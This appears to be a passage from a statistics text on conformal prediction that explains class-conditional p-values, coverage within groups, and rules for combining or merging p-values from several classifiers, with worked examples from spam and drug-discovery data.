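The standard remedy is to rank each new score only against calibration examples with the proposed label:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration examples with label y that score at least as high) / (n_y + 1),

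where n_y is the number of calibration examples with label y. These class-conditional p-values are a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides examples into groups and is named after Piet Mondrian's paintings of rectangles.

Suppose the 19 calibration images are nine 4s, eight 9s and two 7s, and the 7s have the two highest scores, 1.8 and 1.9. A new 7 that scores 1.85 is typical of its class. Its p-value is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10 when it is ranked against all 19 scores, so a test at ε = 0.10 rejects the correct label. Ranking it against only the two 7s raises the p-value to (1 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

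The proof of validity needs only one more step. The examples of one class are exchangeable among themselves, just as the hearts in a well-shuffled deck are in random order. The earlier argument therefore applies within each class, so the error rate is at most ε for each label separately.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured the difference on Spambase with 999 calibration messages and ε = 0.05, averaging over eight random splits. Ranking against all messages gave an error rate of 3.64% on ordinary email and 9.06% on spam. Ranking within each class gave 5.10% and 5.15%.

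Spam made up about 40% of those messages. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) found that the effect is much larger for rarer classes in four collections of chemical compounds. The paper used one minus the predicted probability as the score and set ε = 0.10, so coverage should have been 90%.

| Property predicted | Share of compounds in the rarer class | Coverage of that class, ranked against all | Coverage of that class, ranked within class | Average number of labels, against all → within class |
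|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the enzyme β-secretase 1 | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Crosses the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Triggers a cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Failed clinical trials as toxic | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

The figures in the last row are rough because each test had only about 28 toxic compounds. Still, the sets missed 24 of every 25 toxic compounds, which a chemist would not expect from "90% coverage". The problem was not visible in overall coverage, which was 90.2% for the blood–brain barrier.

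Overall coverage is the average of the two classes' coverage, weighted by class size, so when the common class is above the overall figure, the rare class falls below it by that gap multiplied by the ratio of their sizes. In the blood–brain data, the common class was 3.26 times as large and had 98.1% coverage, 7.9 points above the overall figure. This predicts a shortfall of 25.8 points for the rare class, and the measured shortfall was 25.4. The common class had higher coverage because a classifier usually gives rare labels lower probabilities, even when they are correct, so rare examples tend to rank among the strangest when both classes are ranked together. Changing the model didn't solve the problem. A neural network that reads the molecule's structure directly covered 63.3% of the rare class, about the same as the original model, a random forest.

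Ranking within classes reduces efficiency, as the last column shows. Prediction sets for the toxicity data contain 1.75 of the two possible labels on average, so most compounds keep both labels and the prediction doesn't help with them. Keeping both labels arguably reflects the real uncertainty about a class with so few examples.

It also raises the lowest possible p-value, which makes unsupported inputs harder to reject. With nine 4s, eight 9s and two 7s, the lowest possible p-values are 1/10, 1/9 and 1/3. At ε = 0.05 the test can no longer reject any label, and the prediction set for the K changes from empty to {4, 7, 9}. A class needs at least 19 calibration examples before a test at ε = 0.05 can reject it, and Vovk suggests keeping typical groups above about 100. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* instead proposes putting more of the examples from rare classes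 into the training set and reweighting the calibration scores to keep the result valid.

Separate guarantees are also useful when one kind of error is worse than the other. For example, sending a real email to the spam folder does more harm than letting some spam through. Vovk therefore classifies a message as spam only if the class-conditional p-value of "email" is at most ε, which keeps the share of real email marked as spam to at most ε. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) applies the same reasoning to checking whether portrait photographs meet an international standard. If the system passes a photograph only when "compliant" is the only label in the prediction set, a photograph that breaks a given rule passes that rule's check with probability at most ε.

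Hüllermeier and colleagues rank within classes for another reason. To predict which of six emotions apply to a piece of music, they found the best rule in favour of each emotion and the best rule against it. In problems of this kind, most labels do not apply to most items, so rules against a label nearly always look stronger. Ranking within classes corrects for this by comparing a rule in favour of an emotion only with the rules found for pieces to which that emotion applied.

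### Coverage is an average

Balancing the classes can still leave error rates uneven across other groups. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs on 10% of men and no women, and notes that both groups might object to the 5% figure. In the Spambase experiment with all messages ranked together, the error rate was 6.70% on messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% on messages with many.

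Mondrian conformal prediction can fix this for any groups that the user defines in advance by label, by an input feature such as the number of dollar signs, or by both. It ranks the new score within its group, and coverage is at least 1 − ε in each group. As with classes, each group needs enough calibration examples.

When inputs contain continuous measurements, so that the exact same input practically never occurs twice, no useful method can extend the guarantee from groups to each individual input. Vovk proves that a method with such a guarantee for every possible data source must include each label with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every input. With ten labels and ε = 0.05, its sets contain at least 9.5 labels on average, which is no better than scoring the labels at random.

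*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof that if a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − ε for each individual image, whatever the data source, then its set must include every label with nearly that probability. For any image and any label, say "7", there could be a second data source that is identical to the real one, except that one time in a billion it produces exactly this image, labelled "7". In the second source this image is always a 7, so the method must include "7" in its set with probability at least 1 − ε. But a thousand examples from the second source will almost certainly look just like a thousand from the real one, so the method must include "7" with nearly the same probability for the real source too. The same argument applies to every other label.

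A user could accept a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of all inputs, without naming the subgroups beforehand. Setting ε = 0.005 achieves this, because even if every error fell in one such subgroup, the error rate there would be at most 0.005/0.1 = 5%. However, the prediction sets become larger for all inputs, and the book proves that for numerical predictions no method with this guarantee can improve much on this crude one when the score already describes the data well. This method also needs at least 199 calibration examples, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.005 and no label can be excluded.

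## Combining the p-values of several classifiers

People who need a reliable classifier often train several and pool their answers. The raw outputs are hard to pool because they are on different scales. A support vector machine gives a signed distance from a boundary, a random forest gives the share of its decision trees that voted for a label, and a neural network gives logits of any size. The average of a distance of 3.1 and a vote share of 0.7 is meaningless. Toccaceli and Gammerman (2017), in *Combination of Conformal Predictors for Classification*, faced this problem in ExCAPE, a European drug discovery project that applied several kinds of model to the same chemical compounds. They solved it by turning every output into a conformal p-value. For every model, a p-value of 0.08 for the label "4" means that, if that label is correct, a value that low occurs at most 8% of the time.

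A combination rule takes the p-values that k models give to one label and returns a single number. The user applies the rule once for each label, then forms the prediction set and the credibility as before. Toccaceli and Gammerman say that the combined number should still be valid, which they call necessary, and that it should give smaller prediction sets than the separate models do. Vovk declined to report prediction set sizes for one invalid rule because "efficiency without validity is meaningless".

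### Fisher's and Stouffer's methods

Suppose three models give the label "4" p-values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. None is low enough to reject the label at ε = 0.05, but together they look like stronger evidence against it than any one alone.

The statistician Ronald Fisher's method, from 1932, starts by multiplying the p-values, which gives t = 0.00048. This product is not itself a p-value, because multiplying numbers below 1 gives a small result even when none of them is unusual. Three unremarkable p-values of 0.5 have a product of 0.125. Fisher's method therefore asks how often k independent p-values would have a product of t or less if the label were correct. For two p-values, call the first one x. If x is at most t, the product is always small enough, and otherwise it is small enough with probability t/x. Adding up over all x gives t + t(−ln t). Each further p-value adds one more term, so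 for k of them

p = t · Σ (−ln t)^i / i!, with i running from 0 to k − 1.

In the example, −ln t is 7.64, and the sum is 1 + 7.64 + 7.64²/2 = 37.8. The combined p-value is 0.00048 × 37.8 = 0.018, so the test rejects the label at ε = 0.05. Three p-values of 0.5 would give a combined p-value of 0.66. Textbooks usually describe the same calculation using the fact that −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values has a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.

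Stouffer's method, from 1949, converts each p-value to a z-value, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The three p-values become 1.55, 1.41 and 1.28. Their sum divided by √3 is 2.45, which gives a combined p-value of 0.007.

The two methods respond differently to disagreement between the models.

| p-values | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
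| 0.001, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| 0.01, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.04, 0.04, 1 | 0.045 | 1 |

Stouffer's method gives a lower combined p-value when all the models moderately agree, and Fisher's does when one model finds very strong evidence. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) cites a 1973 proof that Fisher's method is optimal in the limit as the evidence behind each p-value grows. It adds that the method can have low power when only some of the p-values carry a signal. In the third row, one model gives 0.01, but four uninformative models raise Fisher's combined p-value to 0.14.

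The last row matters for unsupported inputs. The imaginary flower with a 20 cm sepal had a p-value of 0.04 as a *versicolor* under both distance scores, but a p-value of 1 under the signed margin. A p-value of 1 has a z-value of minus infinity, so in Stouffer's method it outweighs any evidence from the other scores. Fisher's method only loses some power. Smoothing avoids p-values of exactly 1, but a value very close to 1 has nearly the same effect on Stouffer's method.

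*CODiT* (2022), a method for detecting out-of-distribution time series, combines several conformal p-values of the same input with Fisher's formula. It states that the formula is correct when the p-values are independent draws from a uniform distribution. P-values from several classifiers on the same input rarely meet this condition.

### What dependence does

If the three models are exact copies and each gives the label a p-value of 0.08, Fisher's formula returns 0.019. The second and third models add no evidence against the label, so the combined p-value should still be 0.08.

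When Fisher's method combines three copies of the same p-value, the result is 0.05 or less whenever that p-value is 0.123 or less. A test at ε = 0.05 therefore rejects the true label 12.3% of the time, and a test at ε = 0.01 rejects it 6.1% of the time. With ten copies, the 5% test rejects the true label 21% of the time, and this rate approaches 37% as the number of copies grows. Stouffer's method has higher error rates with three copies, 17% at ε = 0.05 and 9% at ε = 0.01. Toccaceli and Gammerman saw the same pattern in their 2017 experiments with real models, where both methods deviated from validity but Fisher's seemed less affected at low significance levels.

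Real classifiers fall somewhere between copies and independent models. A badly written 4 tends to get an unusual score from all of them, even if they work on different principles. On chemical data, Toccaceli and Gammerman measured correlations of 0.36 to 0.78 between the p-values of three quite different algorithms.

Using separate calibration data for each model does not help much. Vovk divided the Spambase messages into five or ten parts, calibrated on a different part each time, trained on the rest, and combined the resulting p-values by Fisher's method. The error rates were badly wrong, although no two p-values shared a calibration message. The reason is that every p-value concerns the same new message. Each part of the data gives another estimate of how unusual that message is, and with large parts and similar models the estimates nearly coincide. (Fisher's method also fails in a different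 situation, when one calibration set serves many new inputs, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves.)

### Recalibrating the combined value

Some combination rules are valid under any dependence among the p-values, but they have less power as a result. With enough labelled data, the user can instead measure the effect of the dependence and correct for it.

Toccaceli and Gammerman calibrate the combined values using their empirical distribution. They apply the combination rule to calibration examples with their correct labels, then replace each new combined value with the share of calibration values that are no larger. For the label "4", they use only calibration examples that are 4s, as with class-conditional p-values.

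In the example with three copies, suppose there are 999 calibration images of 4s. The new image has a p-value of 0.08, so 79 of the calibration images look at least as strange. Those same 79 have a Fisher value of 0.019 or less. The recalibrated p-value also counts the new image, so it is (1 + 79)/1,000 = 0.08. This is the correct answer, and the calculation doesn't require knowing that the models are copies.

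Recalibration is conformal prediction applied a second time, with the combined value as the score. It has the usual guarantee if it counts the new example, as in the calculation above, and if the calibration examples and the new one get their first-round p-values in the same way. To meet the second condition, one can use a second calibration set for the recalibration or rank all n + 1 examples together in both rounds.

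Recalibration also makes Fisher's formula unnecessary, because the formula always rises with the product t and so ranks inputs in the same order as the product. After recalibration, Fisher's method differs from Stouffer's or from the minimum only in how it ranks combinations of p-values by strangeness. Any other function of the p-values can be used instead. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) applies the idea to several inputs that share one label. It builds a new score from the sorted p-values and proves a coverage guarantee for each class. These scores clearly outperformed rules that only count how many of the separate prediction sets contain a label.

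The lower limit on p-values still applies after recalibration. With 19 calibration images, the letter K might get a p-value of 0.05 from each of three models. Fisher's formula combines these into 0.006, which would be right if the models were independent. The recalibrated value can't go below 0.05, because 19 examples are too few to estimate how often three models are wrong together.

### An experiment with 468,798 compounds

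Toccaceli and Gammerman tested these rules on data from ExCAPE. The task was to predict whether a compound is active against the biological target IDH1. About 1.3% of compounds are active. The data set describes each of the 468,798 compounds by 639,253 structural features, nearly all of them zero for any given compound.

They chose three algorithms that work on different principles: a linear support vector machine, gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and k nearest neighbours. They randomly split the data 50 times into 200,000 training, 100,000 calibration and 168,798 test compounds, keeping the share of active compounds constant. All p-values were class-conditional. The table gives averages over the 50 splits at ε = 0.05. A compound is undecided if its prediction set contains both "active" and "inactive".

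| Rule | Error rate | Undecided | Error rate after recalibration | Undecided after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees alone (best single model) | 0.050 | 103,688 | – | – |
| Fisher | 0.092 | 71,198 | 0.050 | 100,183 |
| Minimum | 0.112 | 70,674 | 0.050 | 106,677 |
| Mean | 0.011 | 134,984 | 0.050 | 101,755 |
| Maximum | 0.005 | 145,895 | 0.050 | 104,912 |

The error rate of Fisher's method was 0.092, a little over halfway between the 0.05 for independent models and the 0.123 for three copies of the same model. At ε = 0.01 it was 0.033, also about halfway between the corresponding rates. Before recalibration, Fisher's method left few compounds undecided mostly because its error rate exceeded ε, and any test can decide more cases if it is allowed more errors.

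Taking the smallest p-value does not preserve validity, as the table shows, although a footnote in the paper states that it does. The minimum is at most ε if any one of the p-values is, which gives the true label three chances of being rejected. For three independent models, the error rate at ε = 0.05 would be 14.3%. The maximum is at most ε only if all the p-values are, so it rejects the true label no more often than a single model does. The maximum is therefore always valid, but here it left 86% of compounds undecided.

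Recalibration brought all four rules to the intended error rate, but the remaining gain was small. At ε = 0.05, Fisher's method left about 3,500 fewer compounds undecided than the boosted trees alone, a reduction of 3.4%. At ε = 0.01, it left 135,880 undecided, compared with 138,626 for the trees, a reduction of 2.0%. It also gave the correct single label to 627 active compounds, compared with 598 for the support vector machine, the best single model on active compounds. The recalibrated minimum and maximum were worse than the boosted trees alone at ε = 0.05.

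The improvement from Fisher's method was at least consistent. The recalibrated method beat each individual model on the F1 score for active compounds, which penalizes both missed actives and inactive compounds labeled as active. A significance test over the 50 splits gave a p-value of at most 0.000013.

Combining the p-values improved the ranking of compounds more clearly than it improved the prediction sets, and the ranking matters more to chemists who can test only a few compounds. Recalibration does not change the ranking, because it never reverses the order of two values. When Fisher's method ranked the compounds, 75% of the ten with the strongest evidence against "inactive" were active, compared with 61%, 65% and 70% for the single models. Among the top 200, the figure was 64%, compared with 51%, 58% and 60%. The mean and the maximum did about as well as Fisher's method in both cases.

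The 2017 experiment was less favourable. It used 138,437 compounds and combined a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest. On average over 20 data sets, the top 25 compounds included 13.3 active ones for the network, 13.8 for the support vector machine and 15.9 for the forest. Combining all three with Fisher's method gave 15.7, so adding the two weaker models to the forest did not help. Toccaceli and Gammerman still recommend trying a combination when several models' scores are already available, because it takes almost no computation.

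Every test input belonged to a known class, as in Boman's comparison of scores, so these experiments do not measure how well a combination detects unsupported inputs.

### Averaging p-values from related models

Averaging is also popular as a way to make up for the data that split conformal prediction uses only for calibration. Cross-conformal prediction rotates the calibration set as in the Spambase experiment above, but takes roughly the average of the p-values instead of Fisher's value. With the average, Vovk found error rates close to ε for both five and ten parts. The results also depended less on how the data were split than with a single calibration set. Over eight random splits, the average confidence had a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.11. *Aggregated Conformal Prediction* uses repeated random samples in place of fixed parts. On two pharmaceutical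 data sets, it reports less variable and smaller prediction sets, though with fewer errors than ε allows.

*On the calibration of aggregated conformal predictors* (Linusson, Norinder and colleagues, 2017) explains when averaged p-values are miscalibrated. Averages of independent uniform numbers bunch around 0.5, because an average is low only if nearly all the numbers are low. For three independent models, the average p-value of a true label is 0.05 or less in only 0.06% of cases, so a test at ε = 0.05 rejects far fewer true labels than the intended 5%. If the models' p-values are identical, their average is exactly calibrated, but averaging brings no benefit.

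How close a set of models comes to either case depends on the learning algorithm. Linusson and colleagues compared ten support vector machines with ten random forests of five trees each, all trained on overlapping parts of one data set. A support vector machine changes little when its training data change slightly, so the ten machines ranked new inputs in much the same way and their averaged p-values were nearly uniform. A forest of five trees can change a lot, so the ten forests disagreed and their averaged p-values clustered near the middle of the range, even though each forest was valid by itself.

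At low ε, this led to fewer errors than intended and needlessly large prediction sets. The mean of 0.011 in the compound experiment reflects the same effect. The median was also too cautious, but less so than the mean. Two other formulas, an extension of Fisher's and one based on the normal distribution like Stouffer's, rejected true labels too often, which is more harmful than being too cautious.

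The median and mean were conservative in these tests, but this may not hold for other models and data. Gauraha and Spjuth (2021), in *Synergy Conformal Prediction*, point out that most ensembles built from p-values have no guarantee of validity. They instead average the models' scores before calibration.

### Learning which model to rely on

Fisher's method and the averages combine p-values the same way for every input. But the best combination can depend on the input, since one model may be better on small molecules and another on large ones. Toccaceli and Gammerman showed this on artificial data with three clusters of points and three support vector machines, each trained on only one cluster. A combiner that learned which machine to use in which region matched the best of the three everywhere.

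For the compounds, a logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, predicted from each compound's features which of the three models would give the most useful p-value. An ideal p-value is uniform when the proposed label is correct and zero when it is wrong. The "weighted" version of the training data rewarded models for low p-values on wrong labels and high ones on correct labels. Rewarding high p-values on correct labels conflicts with the ideal of uniformity, so a "reduced" version left that reward out. In either version, the "hard" rule takes the p-value of the model with the largest predicted weight, and the "soft" rule takes a weighted average of all three p-values.

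At ε = 0.05, after recalibration, both reduced versions had the correct error rate of 0.050 but left more compounds undecided than Fisher's method. The weighted hard rule left 36,616 compounds undecided, about a third as many as Fisher's method, but its error rate was 0.061, which seems modestly too high.

However, the errors fell disproportionately on active compounds, the class that chemists are looking for. Each test set contained about 2,194 of them, and the weighted hard rule gave 559 the single label "inactive". Its error rate on this class was therefore at least 25%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Recalibrated Fisher gave 115 of them that label, or 5.2%. To label a compound as definitely inactive, the test must reject "active", and the weighted hard rule rejected "active" too readily for all compounds, including the active ones.

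A likely reason is that the combiner learned its weights from the calibration set. The training, calibration and test sets use all 468,798 compounds, so there was no separate set for the recalibration. Logistic regression with hundreds of thousands of features can partly memorise the compounds it was trained on. The combined p-values of those compounds then differ from those of new compounds, and exchangeability fails. Fisher's method avoids this problem because it has no weights to fit. A learned combination therefore needs to be recalibrated on examples that weren't used to learn it, which is difficult if one class is rare.

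*Improving Coverage in Combined Prediction Sets with Weighted p-values* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) extends weighted p-values to weights learned in training. A mixture of experts, for example, is a network that computes for each input how much each of its component models should count.

### The most powerful combination

In theory, the best way to combine the p-values follows from a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose we know how likely each observation is under the hypothesis and under one particular alternative. For each observation, we divide the second probability by the first. The test that rejects the hypothesis for the highest ratios, until the rate of false rejections reaches ε, has the fewest missed detections of all tests at that level.

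Here the observation is the list of k p-values, the hypothesis is that the proposed label is correct, and the alternative is that it is wrong. A more powerful test gives smaller prediction sets. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) shows that a prediction set has the smallest expected size exactly when its test is the most powerful against a suitable alternative. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses the lemma to describe the most efficient prediction sets among those valid for exchangeable data.

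The best combining rule can look strange. In this example, two models, A and B, give z-values as in Stouffer's method. For correct labels, both z-values have a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8. For wrong labels, the means are 2 for A and 1 for B, with the same spread and correlation. The table shows how often each rule rejects a wrong label when its threshold is set to reject 5% of correct labels (ε = 0.05).

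| Rule | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|
| Model B alone | 26% |
| Sum of both z-values (Stouffer, recalibrated) | 47% |
| Model A alone | 64% |
| Twice A's z-value minus B's (Neyman–Pearson) | 72% |

Recalibration has made Stouffer's rule valid, but it is still much worse than using A alone because it gives the weaker model, B, as much weight as A. The best rule *subtracts* B's z-value, which contains little evidence of its own but shares most of A's random variation, so subtracting it removes some of A's noise.

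In practice the user doesn't know these distributions and has to estimate the ratio from labelled data. Toccaceli (2019), in *Conformal predictor combination using Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, tested this on artificial data with different degrees of correlation between the models' scores. The method generally outperformed other combinations, provided that the estimate of the ratio was accurate and robust. Toccaceli gives the V-Matrix method as an example of a suitable estimator. It estimates the ratio directly instead of estimating two densities and dividing one by the other. Dividing is risky because the denominator is small and poorly known where correct labels rarely have p-values, which is the region that matters most. A bad estimate reduces the test's power, but recalibrating on fresh data still keeps the test valid.

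A more basic difficulty with unsupported inputs is that the lemma needs a specific alternative. Data with wrong labels on familiar inputs supply one, but they don't show what p-values the letter K would get. Suppose A gives the K a p-value of 0.01 for some label and B gives it 0.001. The z-values are 2.33 and 3.09, and the rule in the last row of the table turns them into a combined p-value of 0.12. The test keeps the label because the rule counts B's very low p-value in the label's favour. Fisher's method, the mean, the minimum and the maximum can't fail in this way, since lowering one p-value never raises the combined p-value. They reject fewer wrong labels in the example for which the optimal rule was designed, but they are safer when the user can't say in advance what the unsupported inputs will look like.

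## Combining p-values when nothing is known about their dependence

Recalibration corrects for dependence between models, but it needs spare labelled examples that every model has scored the same way it scores the new input. A rare class may not have enough such examples, and someone who receives only the p-values can't recalibrate. The alternative is a rule for combining p-values that stays valid however they depend on each other.

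Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, call such a rule a merging function. It is a function F of k p-values that never falls when one of them rises, and that satisfies

P(F(p₁, …, pₖ) ≤ ε) ≤ ε

for every ε between 0 and 1 and for every form of dependence, as long as each p-value is valid on its own.

*Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2021) gives a reason not to assume independence when combining p-values. A test that assumes independence in effect tests both the hypothesis and the independence. If Fisher's method rejects the label "4", either the image is not a 4 or the models are not independent, and we can't tell which from a single set of p-values. When several classifiers classify the same image, we already know that they are not independent.

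### Why the average needs a factor of two

The plain average of the p-values is not a merging function, because under some forms of dependence it can reject true labels at a rate above the significance level ε. In Toccaceli and Gammerman's compound experiment, however, it rejected only 1.1% of true labels at ε = 0.05.

The average of two valid p-values is not always a valid p-value. Let p₁ be uniform between 0 and 1. If p₁ is at most ε, set p₂ = ε − p₁, and otherwise set p₂ = p₁. Then p₂ is uniform too, because the rule only reverses the order of the values between 0 and ε. Whenever p₁ is at most ε, the two p-values sum to ε, so their average is ε/2. The average is therefore ε/2 or less with probability ε, but for a valid p-value this probability is at most ε/2. With ε = 0.10, a test that rejects when the average is at most 0.05 rejects a true label 10% of the time.

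Doubling the average fixes this for any number of p-values and any dependence. If p₁ is uniform, its mean on any event of probability a is at least a/2, because the mean is lowest on the event "p₁ is at most a", where p₁ is spread evenly between 0 and a. The same holds for each of the other p-values, and so for their average. If the event is "the average is at most ε/2", the mean of the average on it is at most ε/2 and at least a/2, so a is at most ε. Valid p-values that are not uniform, such as unsmoothed conformal ones, tend to be higher, so the bound still holds. Ludger Rüschendorf proved this result in 1982, and the example above shows that no factor below 2 is enough.

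Vovk and Wang extend the argument to other kinds of average. For the geometric mean, one averages the logarithms. On an event of probability a, the mean of ln p is at least ln a − 1, so the geometric mean must be multiplied by e, about 2.72. The argument fails for the harmonic mean, which averages 1/p, because the mean of 1/p between 0 and a is infinite. For the harmonic mean, the factor has to grow with the number of p-values, k, roughly as ln k. It is 2.75 for three p-values and 7.5 for a hundred.

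### The main merging functions

Another family uses the sorted p-values. Bernhard Rüger showed in 1978 that k/j times the j-th smallest of k p-values is a valid p-value, for any j chosen in advance. The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean m is at least c with probability at most m/c. If the label is correct, each p-value is at most jε/k with probability at most jε/k, so the expected number of p-values that low is at most jε. The probability that j or more of them are that low is therefore at most jε/j = ε.

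Multiplying the jth smallest of k p-values by k/j gives a combined p-value. With j = 1 this is the Bonferroni rule, k times the smallest p-value. With j = k it is the largest p-value, and with j = k/2 it is twice the median. Gerhard Hommel's 1983 rule takes the lowest result over all j and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

The table applies these rules to three sets of p-values from the previous section, using the exact factors for k = 3.

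| Rule | 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.001, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.04, 0.04, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (3 × smallest) | 0.18 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| Rüger with j = 2 (1.5 × middle) | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Hommel (1.83 × lowest of the above) | 0.18 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2.52 × geometric mean | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 2.75 × harmonic mean | 0.21 | 0.008 | 0.16 |
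| Fisher (assumes independence) | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.045 |

For the first set, Fisher's method gives 0.018, which would reject the label at ε = 0.05. The merging functions give 0.10 or more, so none of them rejects it. Vovk and colleagues prove that no symmetric merging function, meaning one that ignores the order of the p-values, can give a value below the lowest of Rüger's results. The lowest is 0.10 here, so no other merging function that treats the models alike would reject the label either.

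Their proof works as follows for these numbers. Suppose that with probability 0.10 the three p-values are 1/30, 2/30 and 3/30 in random order, and that otherwise all three are 1. Each p-value takes each of the three low values with probability 1/30, so each is valid. A symmetric rule returns the same number for all six orders, so that number comes up at least 10% of the time, and a valid rule can't make it lower than 0.10. The smallest, middle and largest of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 are at least as high as 1/30, 2/30 and 3/30, so the rule can't return less than 0.10 for them either.

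A user who had decided beforehand to rely on the first model alone would have a p-value of 0.06. When the models mildly agree, combining them without assuming anything about their dependence can be worse than using only one. In the second set, however, one model provides strong evidence, and Bonferroni's 0.003 is lower even than Fisher's 0.011.

Merging also raises the number of calibration examples needed. With 19 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and the letter K gets this value from each of three models. Bonferroni turns the three p-values into 0.15, and twice the average turns them into 0.10. To reject at ε = 0.05, each model needs at least 59 calibration images for Bonferroni and 39 for twice the average.

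### How much the missing assumption costs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, compare the thresholds that a rule needs under different assumptions. The next table uses their formulas for three p-values and ε = 0.05 to show how low the uncorrected quantity must be before the test may reject.

| Quantity | Independent p-values | Identical p-values | No assumption |
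|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 0.0170 | 0.05 | 0.0167 |
| Geometric mean | 0.123 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.223 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Lowest of Rüger's results | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.027 |

Fisher's method is equivalent to comparing the geometric mean of the p-values with the threshold for independent p-values. Allowing for any dependence cuts that threshold to about a sixth of its value. If the test uses the smallest p-value instead, the threshold barely changes, because independence is already close to the worst case.

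The bottom row shows a method that R. J. Simes proposed in 1986 for independent p-values. Its threshold is the same for independent and for identical p-values. Chen and colleagues show that among two broad classes of rules, only this method and one based on the Cauchy distribution have that property. This makes the Simes method attractive for combining classifiers, whose p-values fall somewhere between independent and identical. However, it does not guarantee an error rate of at most ε, because other forms of dependence can raise the rate to as much as 9.2% for three p-values at ε = 0.05.

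### Choosing the rule in advance

Choosing a merging function after seeing the p-values would invalidate the result, even though a different function does best in each column of the first table. A user who tries all of Rüger's rules and reports the lowest value is using the Simes method, which has the worst-case error rate of 9.2% given above. With 100 p-values, that rate would be 26%. Hommel's extra factor corrects for this search.

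Vovk and Wang also warn against using half of the p-values to choose a rule for combining the other half. If the p-values are dependent, seeing some of them changes the distribution of the rest, so the rest may no longer be valid.

A simple way to hedge between two methods of combining p-values is to apply both, take the lower result and double it. Vovk and Wang do this with Bonferroni and either the arithmetic or the geometric mean, and prove that when many p-values are combined, no factor smaller than 2 guarantees a valid p-value.

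The choice should depend on how strongly the user expects the p-values to be related. Vovk and Wang simulated 50 and 400 tests of one false hypothesis, with correlations between the test statistics of about 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Bonferroni worked well at the two lower correlations and improved with more tests. At 0.81 it got worse with more tests, and the geometric and arithmetic means did better. This makes sense because Bonferroni multiplies the smallest of 400 p-values by 400, even when they are nearly identical and contain little more evidence than one. The doubled combination of Bonferroni and the geometric mean was often only slightly worse than the better of the two.

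Their rule of thumb is to use the harmonic mean instead of Bonferroni if dependence may be substantial, and the geometric or arithmetic mean if dependence is certainly very strong. The harmonic mean is a compromise between Bonferroni and the other two means. If half of 100 models give a label a p-value of 0.001 and the other half give it 0.1, Bonferroni and twice the arithmetic mean both return 0.10, the geometric rule returns 0.027 and the harmonic rule 0.015. Toccaceli and Gammerman found correlations of 0.36 to 0.78 between three real classifiers. These lie between the simulated cases, so the harmonic mean or a doubled combination seems the natural choice there.

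If one model is known to be better, the user can give it more weight, again choosing the weights in advance. The factor for a weighted arithmetic mean is 2 unless one weight w exceeds one half, in which case it is 1/w. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the rule becomes p₁ + p₂/3 + p₃/3, which gives 0.12 for the first set of p-values, compared with 0.16 for equal weights.

### Rules that can be improved

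A merging function is admissible if no other merging function is at least as low for every set of p-values and lower for some. Using an inadmissible one loses power without strengthening the error guarantee.

Unlike Bonferroni, twice the average is not admissible. This is easiest to see with two p-values, where twice the average is p₁ + p₂ and Bonferroni gives twice the smaller p-value, which is never more. Vovk and colleagues show that Bonferroni is the only admissible symmetric rule for two p-values, so a user with two classifiers has no reason to average their p-values.

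With three or more p-values, one high p-value can keep the average high even when the others are low. For 0.04, 0.04 and 1, twice the average is 0.72. Two distance scores and the signed margin gave p-values like these for the flower with a 20 cm sepal. A rule that avoids this problem gives each p-value p a score of 2 − 2p/ε if p is at most ε, and 0 otherwise, and rejects the label if the scores average at least 1. For a true label, a uniform p-value falls below ε with probability ε and then scores 1 on average, so its expected score is ε. By Markov's inequality, the average score reaches 1 with probability at most ε.

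This rule rejects whenever twice the average is at most ε, and in some cases where twice the average is larger than ε. For 0.04, 0.04 and 1 it gives a combined p-value of 0.16, because at ε = 0.16 the scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Vovk and colleagues study symmetric rules whose result scales in proportion to the p-values. They prove that any such rule that no other one improves on has this form, though its score may be a different decreasing function. They also improve Hommel's rule for four or more p-values, and found a substantial gain in simulations.

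### Exchangeable p-values

P-values are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, as when a user repeats the same procedure with different random splits of the data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that the factor of 2 cannot be lowered even if the p-values are known to be exchangeable.

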